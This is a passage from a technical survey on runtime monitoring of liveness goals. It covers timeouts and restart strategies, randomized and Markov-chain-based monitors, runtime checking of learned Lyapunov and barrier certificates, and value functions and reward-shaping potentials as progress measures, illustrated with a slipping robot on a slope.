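A timeout can call an operator, but it can also stop the run and restart the subtask. In that case, the best T minimizes the total time to success, and it may differ from the T that gives a certain rate of false alarms.

Let F(t) be the probability that a fresh run finishes by time t. An attempt that the monitor cuts off at T lasts at most T, and early finishes save ∫₀ᵀF(t)dt on average. Each attempt succeeds with probability F(T), so success takes 1/F(T) attempts on average. The expected total time is the product:

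E(T) = (T − ∫₀ᵀF(t)dt) / F(T).

*Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) illustrates the effect with a program that finishes after one second with probability 1/100 and otherwise runs forever. Without restarts, it will most likely never finish. If it is restarted after every T = 1 second, the expected total running time E(T) is 1/0.01, or 100 seconds.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that, if F is known, no strategy has a shorter expected time than using the best time limit T for every attempt. A failed attempt leaves the system where it started, so the limit that was best for the first attempt is also best for the second. When there are finitely many possible finishing times, the best T is one of them, so an engineer with 99 recorded times can try each one as T.

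Whether restarting helps depends on how a run's prospects change as it goes on. Setting the derivative of E(T) to zero gives the condition

F′(T) / (1 − F(T)) = 1 / E(T).

The left side is the rate at which runs finish at time T, among those still going. The right side is the long-run rate of success from repeated fresh starts. Restarting is worthwhile once the first rate falls below the second and stays below it.

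With heavy-tailed finishing times, this happens early. In another of Ashur and Har-Peled's examples, a program finishes after exactly i seconds with a probability proportional to 1/i². About 61 per cent of runs finish in the first second, but long runs are common enough to make the mean infinite. A run that has lasted 100 seconds has only a 1 per cent chance of finishing in the next one. Restarting after every second cuts the expected time to about 1.6 seconds. If finishing times are instead spread evenly over an interval, the best T is the end of the interval and restarting gains nothing, because the longer a run lasts, the more likely it is to finish soon.

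The slope robot on flat ground also gains nothing from restarts, since a healthy run gets steadily closer to the goal. But suppose that in one run out of ten, at random, the robot meets the steep slope and gets stuck. The mean time without restarts is then extremely long. Setting T at step 1,920 reduces it to about 2,120 steps, and the best T, a little after step 2,000, reduces it to about 2,030. The best T is later than the 5 per cent timeout because abandoning a healthy run just before it reaches the goal wastes about 1,900 steps. Setting T too late also raises the mean, though less sharply. With T at step 10,000, the mean is about 2,900 steps.

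The formula makes two assumptions that are much safer for software than for robots. The first is that restarting takes no time or effort. But somebody or something has to bring a robot back to its starting point, which makes a later T better. The second is that each attempt is independent of the last. If the steep slope is a permanent part of the route, every attempt meets it and restarts don't help. Restarts also don't help a deterministic policy in an unchanged environment, because it repeats its stall exactly.

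When F is unknown, doubling the limit after each failure can make the expected time infinite. This happens with the program that succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred, because the limits grow faster than the chance of still needing them shrinks. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman devised a sequence that keeps returning to short limits: 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, and so on, where each block is the previous block twice followed by the next power of two. Its first 127 limits add up to 448 seconds, so this program's expected time is only a few times the ideal 100 seconds. If the best fixed T takes an expected time of M, the sequence takes at most a constant times M log M, and no strategy that doesn't know F can guarantee a better order of growth.

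Ashur and Har-Peled found that an even simpler rule, drawing each limit t at random with probability proportional to 1/t², has nearly the same guarantee. They also suggest suspending an overdue run instead of ending it, and resuming it when a longer limit comes up. Programs that solve logic puzzles and plan paths already use restarts like those Luby and colleagues proposed. All these strategies use only elapsed time to decide when to restart, but a pattern in the run itself can also trigger a restart.

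### Giving up at random

Randomness can also replace the deadline. The National Science Foundation (2007) funded a project at the University of Illinois at Chicago on monitors that occasionally toss a coin to decide whether to give up on a liveness requirement. The longer the requirement remains unmet, the more likely it is that a toss has ended the run, but there is no step at which the monitor always gives up.

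Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan show in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of Randomization in Finite State Monitors* that randomization adds nothing to a finite-memory monitor that must never raise a false alarm. The requirements for which such monitors exist are all safety properties. If false alarms are allowed but every violation must lead to an alarm with probability one, randomization extends the range to some "almost safety" properties, which are unions of countably many safety properties. F goal is an almost safety property because it means "goal within 1 step, or within 2 steps, or within 3 steps", and so on.

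For F goal, the construction gives a monitor that tosses a fair coin at every step before the goal and rejects the run on tails. A run that never reaches the goal will eventually be rejected with probability 1. A run that reaches it has some chance of avoiding rejection, but for a healthy robot that takes 1,800 steps, that chance is 2^−1800, or about 10^−542.

The idea is usable if the coin is heavily biased, so that the monitor gives up with a probability of about 1 in 35,000 at each step. This lets 95 per cent of healthy robots finish, but rejecting a stuck robot takes 35,000 steps on average, about eighteen times as long as with a fixed timeout that has the same false-alarm rate. The coin is better when the engineer has underestimated how long healthy runs take. If they took 3,600 steps instead of 1,800, the coin would reject about 10 per cent of them, while a timeout at step 1,920 would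 reject them all.

*Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* defines acceptance accuracy, which captures false alarms, and rejection accuracy, which captures missed violations. The coin monitor for F goal misses no violation in the long run, but its false alarms have no fixed limit. Chadha and colleagues prove that only safety properties have finite-memory monitors that keep every run's rejection probability a fixed distance from some threshold. For F goal, a successful run that arrives late enough is almost as likely to be rejected as one that never arrives. The property "the robot returns to its dock infinitely often" is not an almost safety property, so no coin monitor for it can catch every violation and also give every correct run some chance of being accepted.

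### When a timeout goes wrong

A timeout calibrated on past runs is only as good as their resemblance to new ones. The slope robot shows how little has to change. The table gives the approximate results of keeping the timeout at step 1,920 while the ground varies:

| Ground | Mean steps to the goal | Runs that the timeout stops |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, slip probability 0.25 | 1,800 | 5% |
| Slope with a = 1/16 | 1,920 | about half |
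| Slope with a = 1/8 | 2,110 | about 19 in 20 |
| Slope with a = 1/4 | 4,300 | nearly all |
| Flat, slip probability 0.30 | 2,250 | nearly all |
| Slope with a = 1/2 | 10^48 | all, in practice |

The robot gets stuck only in the last row. On the slope with a = 1/8, a typical run at step 1,920 is less than 200 steps from the goal, but the timeout raises the same alarm for it as for the stuck run. These alarms are correct if the contract sets a deadline of 1,920 steps. But if the engineer chose that number only to detect stalls, most of them are false, and the conformal guarantee does not apply, because runs on a slope are not exchangeable with runs on flat ground.

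A single timeout can work poorly when starting distances vary, even if the ground stays the same. Suppose healthy robots are equally likely to start at any distance between 5 and 15. A timeout of about 2,700 steps gives a 5 per cent false-alarm rate overall, but almost all the false alarms occur in runs that start farthest away. A robot starting at distance 15 needs 2,800 steps on average, and the timeout stops more than four out of five such runs. A robot starting at distance 5 should arrive after 800 steps, so if it stalls, the alarm comes about 1,900 steps later than that. The conformal guarantee still holds because the false-alarm rate averages 5 per cent over all starts, but it doesn't limit the rate for any particular starting distance.

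Letting T depend on the start fixes this. On flat ground, a robot that starts at distance d takes 200(d − 1) steps on average, with a variance of 600(d − 1). Adding 1.645 standard deviations to the mean gives a 5 per cent timeout for each d. Without such a formula, an engineer can divide each recorded time by a rough estimate of how long that run should take and apply the conformal rule to the ratios. A good estimate evens out the error rates across starts. The guarantee on the average error rate holds even with a bad estimate, provided that the estimate doesn't depend on the calibration runs.

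The least visible problem is calibration data that a time limit has already cut short. Training runs usually end after a fixed number of steps, and if that limit is tight, slow runs that would have succeeded are recorded as failures. Suppose training stops the slope robot at step 1,850. On flat ground, about a quarter of healthy runs are unfinished at that point. The 95 per cent quantile of the recorded successes is then about 1,842 steps, and a timeout set there stops about 29 per cent of healthy runs instead of the intended 5.

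The number of runs that hit the limit reveals this, but the recorded times do not, because they all lie below the limit. An engineer should therefore keep the runs that hit the limit in the ranking, as times of unknown length above 1,850. Out of 99 runs on flat ground, about 25 would be such runs, and the 95th smallest time would be among them. The data then show only that the timeout has to be later than step 1,850, and finding out how much later requires new runs with a longer limit.

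## Judging an open obligation from the run so far

A timeout set from old runs is unreliable when the new run differs from them, as it was when the ground became steeper. A monitor can avoid this by comparing the run with its own past, using either how long earlier obligations stayed open or whether the system keeps returning to the same few states. Neither can prove a stall, so LTL3 still gives "inconclusive", but either can support a prediction.

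### Comparing a wait with earlier waits

Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces*, start from two seven-cycle runs of a system that must satisfy G(request → F grant), meaning that every request is eventually granted. In the first run, requests arrive at cycles 1 and 4, and the only grant comes at cycle 3. In the second, requests arrive at cycles 1, 4 and 7, and grants come at cycles 3 and 6. Both runs end with an open request, so the verdict for both is inconclusive under LTL3 and presumably false under RV-LTL. An engineer would worry only about the first, because the second system answered each earlier request within two cycles and its last request arrived only in the final cycle.

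The counting semantics separates the two runs by giving every formula a pair of numbers at every position. The first number is the fewest further steps that could show the formula to be true, and the second is the fewest that could show it to be false. The symbol ∞ means that only an infinite run could show it, and a dash means that no continuation can. For "if there is a request now, a grant follows", the pairs at the requests are:

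| Request at cycle | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, –), granted at 3 | (2, –), granted at 3 |
| 4 | (4, ∞), still open | (2, –), granted at 6 |
| 7 | no request | (1, ∞), still open |
| Verdict on the whole formula | presumably false | presumably true |

In the first run, the request at cycle 4 can be granted at cycle 8 at the earliest, a wait of four steps. The longest wait that ended in a grant was two steps, so the monitor's verdict is that this request will presumably go unanswered. In the second run, the open request needs at least one more step, which is within the range already seen. No finite run can settle the formula as a whole, so its pair is (∞, ∞). The monitor therefore combines its verdicts on the individual positions and reports the worst.

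The first run gets its bad verdict at cycle 6, when the open request has first waited longer than the earlier one did. For requests like these, the method is therefore a timeout set by earlier waits in the same run. A late grant cancels the verdict, and its longer wait becomes the new limit.

The false-alarm rate of such a timeout depends on the number of waits observed so far. If the waits are exchangeable and never tie, the next one is longer than all n before it with probability 1/(n + 1). That is one half at the second request and 5 per cent at the twentieth. A healthy system that handles 100 requests would cause about four false alarms on average, most of them early. The limit also never decreases. If one grant takes 300 cycles in a run where the others take two, a later stall goes unnoticed for 300 cycles.

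The history also helps in judging the robot that shuttles between two rooms forever, a case RV-LTL judges wrongly. Bartocci and colleagues test a formula of this kind, which requires a signal to settle at either true or false. Their verdict is "presumably false" when the signal has changed every two cycles and has just changed again, and "presumably true" when it has kept its last value for four cycles, longer than ever before.

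A subtask policy that runs for the first time has no earlier waits to compare with, so the rules use the values of p so far. For F p on a run of three steps in which p never held, the pair is (3, ∞) and the verdict is "presumably false", because p has been false at every step and the rules predict that it will stay false. For the slope robot, this is no better than RV-LTL. Bartocci and colleagues suggest drawing on a database of other runs. For a subtask that happens once per run, the method then becomes an ordinary timeout, set at the slowest success on record. With 99 recorded runs on flat ground, that would be near step 1,980.

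The verdict can also depend on how the engineer writes the formula. "At every step, r or g will still occur", "r or g occurs infinitely often" and "r occurs infinitely often or g does" are equivalent. On a test run where g occurs every second step, the first two versions get "presumably false" and the third "presumably true". Bartocci and colleagues call the first of these verdicts a weakness of their approach. This dependence on wording matters for contracts because engineers often rewrite formulas, assuming that equivalent ones are interchangeable.

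### The most likely explanation of a run

Counting waits ignores which states the system was in while it waited. Fischer uses those states and assumes that the system is a finite Markov chain, so the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The monitor has no model of the chain, only the sequence of states and p_min, a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition.

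From the run so far, the monitor builds the chain that makes that run most probable. This chain has exactly the states and transitions that occurred, with their observed frequencies as probabilities. In the run a, a, a, b, c, a, a, b, for example, a is followed three times by a and twice by b, so the transition from a to b gets probability 2/5. Adding a transition that never occurred would take probability away from those that did, and among chains with only the observed transitions, the observed frequencies make the run most probable.

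The verdict depends only on this chain's final component, the set of states that the system could reach from its current state by transitions it has already used. (If the current state is new, this set is empty and the monitor waits.) The system can also get from each of these states to the current one, because the run did so. No observed transition leads out of the component, so in the most likely chain the run stays there forever and, with probability 1, visits every state in it infinitely often. The probability that the run satisfies the formula is therefore either 0 or 1. For "the robot returns to its dock infinitely often", it is 1 if the dock is in the component and 0 if it isn't.

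Until the robot reaches the goal, this verdict for F goal is "false" whenever the current state has been seen before, because none of the observed states is the goal. This is true for healthy and stalled robots alike, so any distinction between them must come from the confidence reported with the verdict.

Fischer defines the confidence as a likelihood ratio. It compares the probability of the run under the most likely chain with its probability under the best rival, where a rival is any chain in which the verdict might be wrong. Let m be the number of times the run has left the least-left state of the final component. Then the confidence is at least

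(1 / (1 − p_min))^m.

A rival that can produce the observed run contains every observed transition. It must also have a way out of the component, since otherwise the run would stay there and the verdict would be right. So some state r in the component has an exit with probability p of at least p_min. The run left r at least m times and never took this exit. Deleting the exit and dividing the probabilities of r's other transitions by 1 − p, so that they add up to 1 again, gives an altered chain. In this chain, every observed departure from r is more likely by a factor of 1/(1 − p), which is at least 1/(1 − p_min), and the other observed transitions are as likely as before. The altered chain therefore gives the run a probability at least (1/(1 − p_min))^m times the rival's, and the most likely chain gives it a probability at least as high as the altered chain does.

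With p_min = 0.05, each departure multiplies the confidence by 1/0.95, or about 1.053. The confidence is 19.6 after 58 departures and 20.6 after 59, so reaching 20 requires at least 59 departures from every state in the component. The bound is tight because a rival with a single exit, of probability p_min at the state left least often, reaches it. The method needs p_min because if exits could be arbitrarily unlikely, some rival would always fit the run almost as well, and the confidence would stay at 1.

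A confidence of 20 does not mean that the verdict has a 95 per cent probability of being right, because that probability also depends on how common the different chains are. *Enforcing ω-Regular Properties in Markov Chains by Restarting* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2021) uses, for another purpose, a bound that is closer to an error rate. If a set of states has an exit, the probability that the system leaves each state in the set k times without taking the exit is at most (1 − p_min)^k. For 59 departures from each state and p_min = 0.05, this is 4.8 per cent. The bound applies to one set chosen in advance, but a long run may pass through many sets.

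The confidence grows without limit in almost every run, because a finite chain eventually enters a component that it never leaves and keeps revisiting every state in it. Its growth rate depends on the component's size. Fischer tested this on a family of artificial chains by estimating the share of runs that satisfy a property, which was about 0.58. One method stopped every run after the same number of steps, and the other stopped a run when its confidence reached 100. The confidence-based method came close to the true value much sooner when components were small, but was less efficient when they were large because it spent most of its steps waiting to reach rarely visited states.

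### Confidence on the slope

This problem is severe for the slope robot. If every distance, in steps of 0.01, is a state and a = 1/2, no transition has a probability below 1/4, so p_min = 0.25 and 11 departures are enough for a confidence of 20. False alarms are rare on flat ground. The final component always includes the closest position the robot has reached, and the probability of leaving that position 11 times without moving forwards is (1/4)^11. Over the 900 positions on the way to the goal, this adds up to less than one false alarm in 4,000 runs.

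The stuck robot takes a long time to leave every state 11 times, even though it spends its time within about 0.2 of distance 6. Occasionally an excursion takes it to a position closer than any before. It leaves that position only two or three times on average before a forward step creates a new closest position, whose count starts at zero. States at the far end of the component also have low counts, because the robot crossed them only a few times on its way down. So m stays low as the run gets longer. Even after 100,000 steps, fewer than one in ten stuck robots would have triggered an alarm.

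The mathematics is correct here, because the stuck robot does not violate F goal and a confident "false" would be wrong. The method detects traps, which are sets of states with no way out. If a robot has locked itself into a room with three cells and p_min is 0.05, the confidence reaches 20 once the robot has left each cell 59 times, and it keeps rising after that.

Coarser states make the stuck robot look more like a trapped one. Suppose the monitor rounds every distance down to a whole number. On flat ground the robot spends about 200 steps in each unit before crossing into the next, so an engineer might set p_min to 0.005. A confidence of 20 then requires 598 departures from each unit, counting steps that stay within the unit. The healthy robot makes only about 200, which gives a confidence of 2.7. The stuck robot moves between the units on either side of distance 6 and reaches 598 departures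 from both at around step 2,400, still after the timeout at step 1,920. In about a third of runs, the monitor fails to reach a confidence of 20 because the robot slips back across distance 7 once after crossing it. The unit above then joins the component with roughly 200 departures, and the robot almost never returns to add more.

Rounding can also invalidate the confidence. A robot that has just entered a unit from above needs at least 100 steps to leave through the bottom, while a robot at the lower edge may leave at the next step. The rounded sequence is not a Markov chain, because the chance of leaving depends on more than the rounded state. The 0.005 is therefore an average rate, not a lower bound that holds at every step, and the 598 departures cannot be counted as 598 separate chances to leave.

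### Restarting suspect runs

If the system can be restarted, a monitor doesn't have to be right about each run, as long as it eventually lets a good one continue. Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues (2020), in *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains*, had already used the final component in this way. They monitor ω-regular properties, which include everything LTL can express, and call a run suspect if staying in its current component for ever would violate the property. Their "cautious" monitor restarts the system as soon as the run becomes suspect. It needs no information about the chain, not even p_min.

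The guarantee requires only that a fresh run satisfy the property with positive probability. Then, with probability 1, the monitor restarts the system only finitely many times, and the run after the last restart satisfies the property. A violating run almost surely ends in a component that violates the property and uses every transition in it, at which point the run is suspect and the monitor aborts it. A run that the monitor never aborts therefore almost surely satisfies the property. The restarts almost surely stop because some finite path leads into a good component without the run becoming suspect on the way or later, and every fresh run has the same positive chance of taking such a path. If no run can satisfy the property, the restarts continue forever, but the record of restarts doesn't prove that this is the reason.

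The number of restarts can be finite and still very large. For F goal, a run becomes suspect when it first returns to a state it has already visited, which the slope robot does as soon as it slips after a forward step. To avoid a restart, it has to take 900 forward steps in a row. The probability of this on flat ground is (3/4)^900, so the cautious monitor would restart a healthy robot about 10^112 times on average. A simpler rule for F goal, with the same guarantee, allows the first run one step, the second two steps, and so on. The robot would then arrive at around the 1,660th attempt, after about 1.4 million steps in total. Without a monitor, it could have arrived in 1,800.

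The "bold" monitor of Esparza and colleagues waits for more evidence. It counts departures from every state of the current component, starting when that component first appears, and restarts only if the smallest count reaches a threshold. The threshold rises with each new component in the same run, because each is another opportunity for a false alarm. For the i-th component it is

(i − log₂ ε) / (−log₂(1 − p_min)),

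which keeps the chance of wrongly aborting a good run there below ε/2^i. These chances add up to at most ε over the whole run. With p_min = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the first component needs 72 departures and the tenth needs 194, compared with the 59 that were enough for a single component chosen in advance. If a fresh run satisfies the property with probability q, the bold monitor restarts at most 1/(q(1 − ε)) times on average, close to the best that any monitor could do.

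On the slope, the rising threshold makes the bold monitor even slower than the confidence score. By the time the robot reaches distance 7, it has moved through 300 new closest positions and slipped the first time it left about 75 of them, and each slip produced a new component. With p_min = 0.25, the threshold has then risen to about 190 departures from every state, which the stuck robot will not reach in any useful time.

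If p_min is unknown, the monitor can replace the factor 1/(−log₂(1 − p_min)) by 1 in the first run, 2 in the second, 3 in the third, and so on. The guarantee still holds, and the expected number of steps before the last restart stays finite. Doubling the factor after every restart does not ensure this, for the same reason that doubling a timeout can fail. Whether or not p_min is known, the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the largest component. Some exponential growth is unavoidable. Esparza and colleagues describe a chain in which the system must win n coin tosses in a row before its outcome, good or bad, is decided. Even a monitor given the full chain needs at least 2^n steps on average there.

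Esparza and colleagues tested the monitors on a standard collection of probabilistic models. One model has a series of small components that the system leaves with probability 1/2 at each step. On this model, the cautious monitor restarted 2,033 times on average before a run satisfied the property, while the bold monitor with ε = 0.1 restarted 1.3 times, close to the ideal of 1.0. In a grid world with about 309,000 states, whose final components had around 2,500 states each, the bold monitor had not finished after two hours because bad runs could not visit so many states often enough to trigger a restart.

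All these monitors have to recognise when a state recurs. *Black-box Testing Liveness Properties of Partially Observable Stochastic Systems* (Esparza and Grande, 2023) removes this requirement with a strategy that observes only whether the events named in the property are happening and uses a few counters instead of a list of states. Suppose a robot has to return to its dock infinitely often. After the n-th restart, the strategy lets the robot run in blocks of 2n steps. After each block, it checks the second half of the whole run since that restart, and restarts the robot if it did not visit the dock in that half. After the fourth restart, for example, it checks for a visit in the last 4 of the first 8 steps, then in the last 8 of the first 16.

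A fixed window would not work here, because the robot may need longer than the window to return to its dock. The growing half-run allows longer gaps as the run proceeds, and the growing blocks give later runs more time to reach the dock at all. If satisfying runs have positive probability, then with probability 1 the number of restarts is again finite and the last run satisfies the property. The observations don't have to form a Markov chain, as long as the hidden system behind them is a finite one. The strategy therefore suits coarse states, although it provides no confidence in any single run.

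The strategy is also often faster. In the grid world, where only 9 per cent of runs satisfied the property, the last restart came after about 171,000 steps on average with blocks of 2n, while the cautious and bold monitors both timed out. It was slower on a model of a fault-tolerant circuit, where it needed about 31,000 steps and the older monitors needed 7,000 to 11,000. Esparza and Grande use the strategy to search for runs that violate a specification, but it works the same way for runs an engineer wants to keep.

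The guarantee covers only which run is the last, not how long that run takes to reach its goal. On the slope with a = 1/2, where even a stuck robot eventually arrives, a monitor that never restarts the robot fully meets the guarantee. To detect that the robot has stopped getting closer, the monitor needs more than states and waiting times. It has to measure how far the robot still is from its goal.

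## Ranking functions and potentials as progress measures

If the slope robot never slipped, every step would take it 0.01 closer to its goal, and it would arrive after 900 steps. An observer could tell at each step whether the robot was still on course, without waiting for it to arrive.

A ranking function extends this idea to other systems. It assigns every state x a number V(x) that is never negative, and it falls by at least a fixed amount ε > 0 at every step that starts outside the goal:

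V(xₜ₊₁) ≤ V(xₜ) − ε.

After n such steps, V is at most V(x₀) − nε. V cannot be negative, so n is at most V(x₀)/ε, and the system must reach the goal within that many steps. For the robot that never slips, V can be the remaining distance, which starts at 9, so the bound is 9/0.01 = 900 steps.

The requirement that V fall by at least ε at every step before the goal is a safety property, because two consecutive states are enough to show a violation. A run that never reaches the goal must violate this requirement at some step, so a monitor that checks every step will catch every stall. No monitor for F goal could do this without false alarms. However, the check on V also rejects some runs that would have reached the goal.

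Nguyễn, Gilray and colleagues (2018) apply the same idea to computer programs in *Size-Change Termination as a Contract*. Termination is a liveness property, so they enforce a safety property that implies it. Whenever a function calls itself, their monitor compares the sizes of the new inputs with those of earlier calls. It stops the program if the calls follow a pattern that could repeat forever without any input shrinking. They accept that this will stop some programs that would have finished.

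A Lyapunov function V is the continuous-time counterpart of a ranking function. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along the system's path. For a system ẋ = f(x), this means that V's rate of change, ∇V(x)·f(x), must be negative outside the goal. These conditions prove that the system approaches the goal, but not that it ever reaches it. For example, if ẋ = −x and V = x², the distance to zero halves every 0.69 time units but never becomes zero.

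Subtask contracts avoid this problem if their goal is a region. As long as V falls at a rate of at least c outside the region, the system arrives within V(x₀)/c, a bound similar to the earlier one. For example, if the region is |x| ≤ 1, a system that starts at 10 enters it after about 2.3 time units. V starts at 100 and falls at a rate of at least 2 outside the region, so the bound is 50 time units, about twenty times the actual time.

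### Checking a learned certificate during the run

A ranking or Lyapunov function is a certificate only if its conditions hold everywhere. Engineers often train the certificate as a neural network together with the policy, and the training penalises violations only at the states it visits. Without a model of the system, nobody can check the rest. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, propose a monitor called CertPM that checks the conditions at the states the system actually reaches. For a Lyapunov function, it does the following at each observed state xₙ:

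1. If xₙ is in the goal and V(xₙ) is not zero, raise an alarm.
2. If V(xₙ) is negative, raise an alarm.
3. If xₙ is outside the goal and V(xₙ) is positive, wait for the next observation and estimate V's rate of change as (V(xₙ₊₁) − V(xₙ)) / (tₙ₊₁ − tₙ). If the estimate is zero or more, raise an alarm.
4. Otherwise, raise no alarm.

Under these rules, CertPM raises no alarm if V is exactly zero outside the goal, although a Lyapunov function must be positive there. It would therefore miss a robot that stalled at such a state. Yu and colleagues train V with a non-negative output, which still allows zero. Raising an alarm whenever V is zero or less outside the goal would close this small gap.

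The estimate in step 3 is an average over the interval Δt between two observations, and it can differ from the rate at xₙ itself. For barrier functions, which are certificates for safety, Yu and colleagues bound the difference by

½ Δt (C_B L_f + C_f L_B) C_f.

C_f limits the system's speed, C_B limits the steepness of the certificate, and L_f and L_B limit how quickly that speed and steepness vary between states. The bracket times the last C_f is the fastest the rate can change over time. The factor ½Δt comes from averaging over the interval, so halving the time between observations halves the bound.

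CertPM leaves no margin for this error, so it may raise an alarm even when the Lyapunov condition holds at xₙ. The alarm still means that the condition was violated somewhere between the two observations, provided the observations are exact and the system stays outside the goal between them. If V is no lower at the second observation than at the first, its rate of change must have been zero or positive at some point in between. However, the estimate can miss a violation if V rises and falls again within one interval.

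Yu and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. It observed 1,200 states per flight, one every 0.1 seconds, and the violations became new training data for the policy and the certificate. For the Lyapunov function, they monitored 25,000 flights and collected 3,000 violations. Retraining raised the share of time in which the function decreased as required from 83.13 to 91.32 per cent. (A violation rate of 17 per cent would give about five million violating observations in that many flights, so the 3,000 cannot include all of them.)

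A separate experiment with a barrier function compared CertPM with a simpler monitor that flagged only unsafe states. The drone was in a safe position 99.13 per cent of the time after retraining with CertPM's data, and 96.61 per cent of the time after retraining with the simpler monitor's data.

These experiments measure repair, not how quickly or reliably the monitor detects a stall. CertPM would raise far too many alarms as a stall detector, even after retraining. If the function fails to decrease 8.68 per cent of the time, about 100 of the 1,200 observations in a flight would trigger an alarm.

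### What a certificate alarm means

An alarm from CertPM means that the proof no longer holds, though the system may still reach its goal. The policy may have stalled, the environment may have changed, or the certificate may have been wrong at that state from the start. Before retraining, the drone in the barrier experiment was safe 94 per cent of the time, but one of the certificate's conditions held only 45 per cent of the time, so most violations of that condition occurred while the drone was safe.

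In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check a certificate slightly ahead of the system. At each step, their monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a set horizon, and verifies the barrier function where that region might lead to danger. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, this took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, while the controller acted every 100 milliseconds. Verifying one of the networks over the whole state space had not finished after two hours.

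For that network, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a 40-step lookahead and in 164 with a 200-step lookahead. A certificate can thus be wrong in some states and still be good enough for the states that a run visits. Henzinger and colleagues expect the method to work for Lyapunov functions too, but tested only barrier functions.

The robot on the slope shows why CertPM needs a deterministic system. With distance as V, CertPM would raise an alarm at every slip, which is about 450 times in a healthy run on flat ground. Giacobbe and colleagues point out that a single transition can reveal a violation in a deterministic system, but not in a random one, where V only has to fall in expectation.

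### Measures without a proof

Most subtask policies have no certificate, but an engineer can still monitor a number that usually falls as the policy nears its goal. The simplest such number is the straight-line distance to the goal. It needs no training and works well on open ground. It can be badly misleading when a wall is in the way, because a robot one metre from the goal may still have to drive around the building.

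For a task with several stages, the monitor can also measure progress by the smallest number of transitions from its automaton's current state to acceptance. In the nine-room task of Jothimurugan and colleagues, this number is 2 at the start, 1 after the first stop and 0 at the end. It does not depend on the layout of the building, so after the first stop it is 1 in both the top-left and the bottom-right room, although the bottom-right room has no direct way to the final stop. The number also stays the same while a subtask policy is working, so the monitor must combine it with a finer measure to detect a stall within a subtask.

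A learned value function can provide this finer measure. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, give the agent a reward of 1 when it first reaches the goal and discount it by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step it takes to get there. In a deterministic environment, a state k steps from the goal has the value V = γᵏ under the best policy, so

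k = log V / log γ.

With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.366 corresponds to 100 remaining steps. Unlike straight-line distance, this estimate accounts for walls. If the value function was trained only on flat ground, it gives an estimate of about 1,000 steps for the slope robot at distance 6. It still gives about 1,000 after the robot has been stuck there for 100,000 steps, so a monitor can detect that the estimate is no longer falling.

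The formula magnifies errors in V far from the goal. If V is off by 0.001, the estimate changes by less than a third of a step at a true distance of 100 steps, but by about 15 steps at 500. At 1,000 steps, the true value of V is only 0.00004. Overestimating it by 0.001 gives an estimate of 683 steps, while underestimating it by 0.001 makes V negative, so the formula gives no estimate. Long tasks therefore need a γ closer to 1.

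Long-range values are also the hardest to learn. Jeon and Lee explain that a network usually learns them from its own shorter-range estimates and inherits their errors. The usual update also picks the route with the highest estimated value, which favours overestimates and makes the goal seem closer than it is. They instead train on short segments first and then join neighbouring segments in pairs, so a 1,000-step route takes about 10 rounds of joining. On five difficult benchmark tasks, this raised the average score to 64, from a previous best of 55. The score measures how well policies reach their goals, so it is only indirect evidence that the values would make a good monitor.

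Randomness changes the meaning of V. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury et al., 2026) gives the example of a teleporter that sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. The whole trip takes 2 steps via one and 11 via the other. With γ = 0.99, the correct value is the average of γ² and γ¹¹, or 0.938, which the formula converts to 6.4 steps. An earlier learning rule, designed for deterministic environments, treats the lucky outcome as one the agent can choose, so it gives 2 steps even with more data.

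Even a correct value combines the distance to the goal with the probability of reaching it. If the second place were a dead end, V would be half of γ², or 0.49, and the formula would give 71 steps. But the agent would either arrive after 2 steps or never arrive, so a monitor that expected a steady countdown from 71 would be wrong in both cases.

Many policies are trained to minimise a discounted sum of costs. Let J(x) be the expected discounted sum from state x, ℓ(x) the cost of the current step, and γ the discount factor. In a deterministic system, J(x) = ℓ(x) + γJ(x′), where x′ is the next state, so J falls only if ℓ(x) is greater than (1 − γ)J(x). Suppose γ = 0.9 and a step costs 0.1 and leads to a state with J = 5. Before the step, J was 0.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6, so J rises from 4.6 to 5 even though the run is going exactly as planned.

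### Potentials that help in training

Reinforcement learning has long used similar measures to speed up training. If the only reward comes at the goal, a learner may search for a long time before it finds any, so reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. These added rewards can teach the wrong behavior. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it earned rewards for approaching its goal.

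Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, show how to avoid this. They choose a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. Over a whole run, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so the extra rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This sum is the same for every policy, so the best policy without the extra rewards is still the best with them. Ng and colleagues construct potentials from distances and from subgoals. These correspond to the first two measures of the previous section with the sign reversed, since a potential should rise towards the goal.

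Every potential leaves the best policy unchanged, so this guarantee doesn't show whether a potential would make a good monitor. A monitor that used a constant potential, for example, would report every run as stalled. A potential that rises away from the goal may slow training, and a monitor that used it would raise alarms when a robot advances but not when it retreats.

Training can recover from a bad potential. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping rewards have the same effect on a learner's updates as adding the potential to its initial estimates of action values, which the learner gradually corrects with experience. But a monitor with a fixed potential repeats the potential's errors on every run, so an engineer who wants to reuse a potential should first check it on recordings of both successful and stalled runs.

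### Detours

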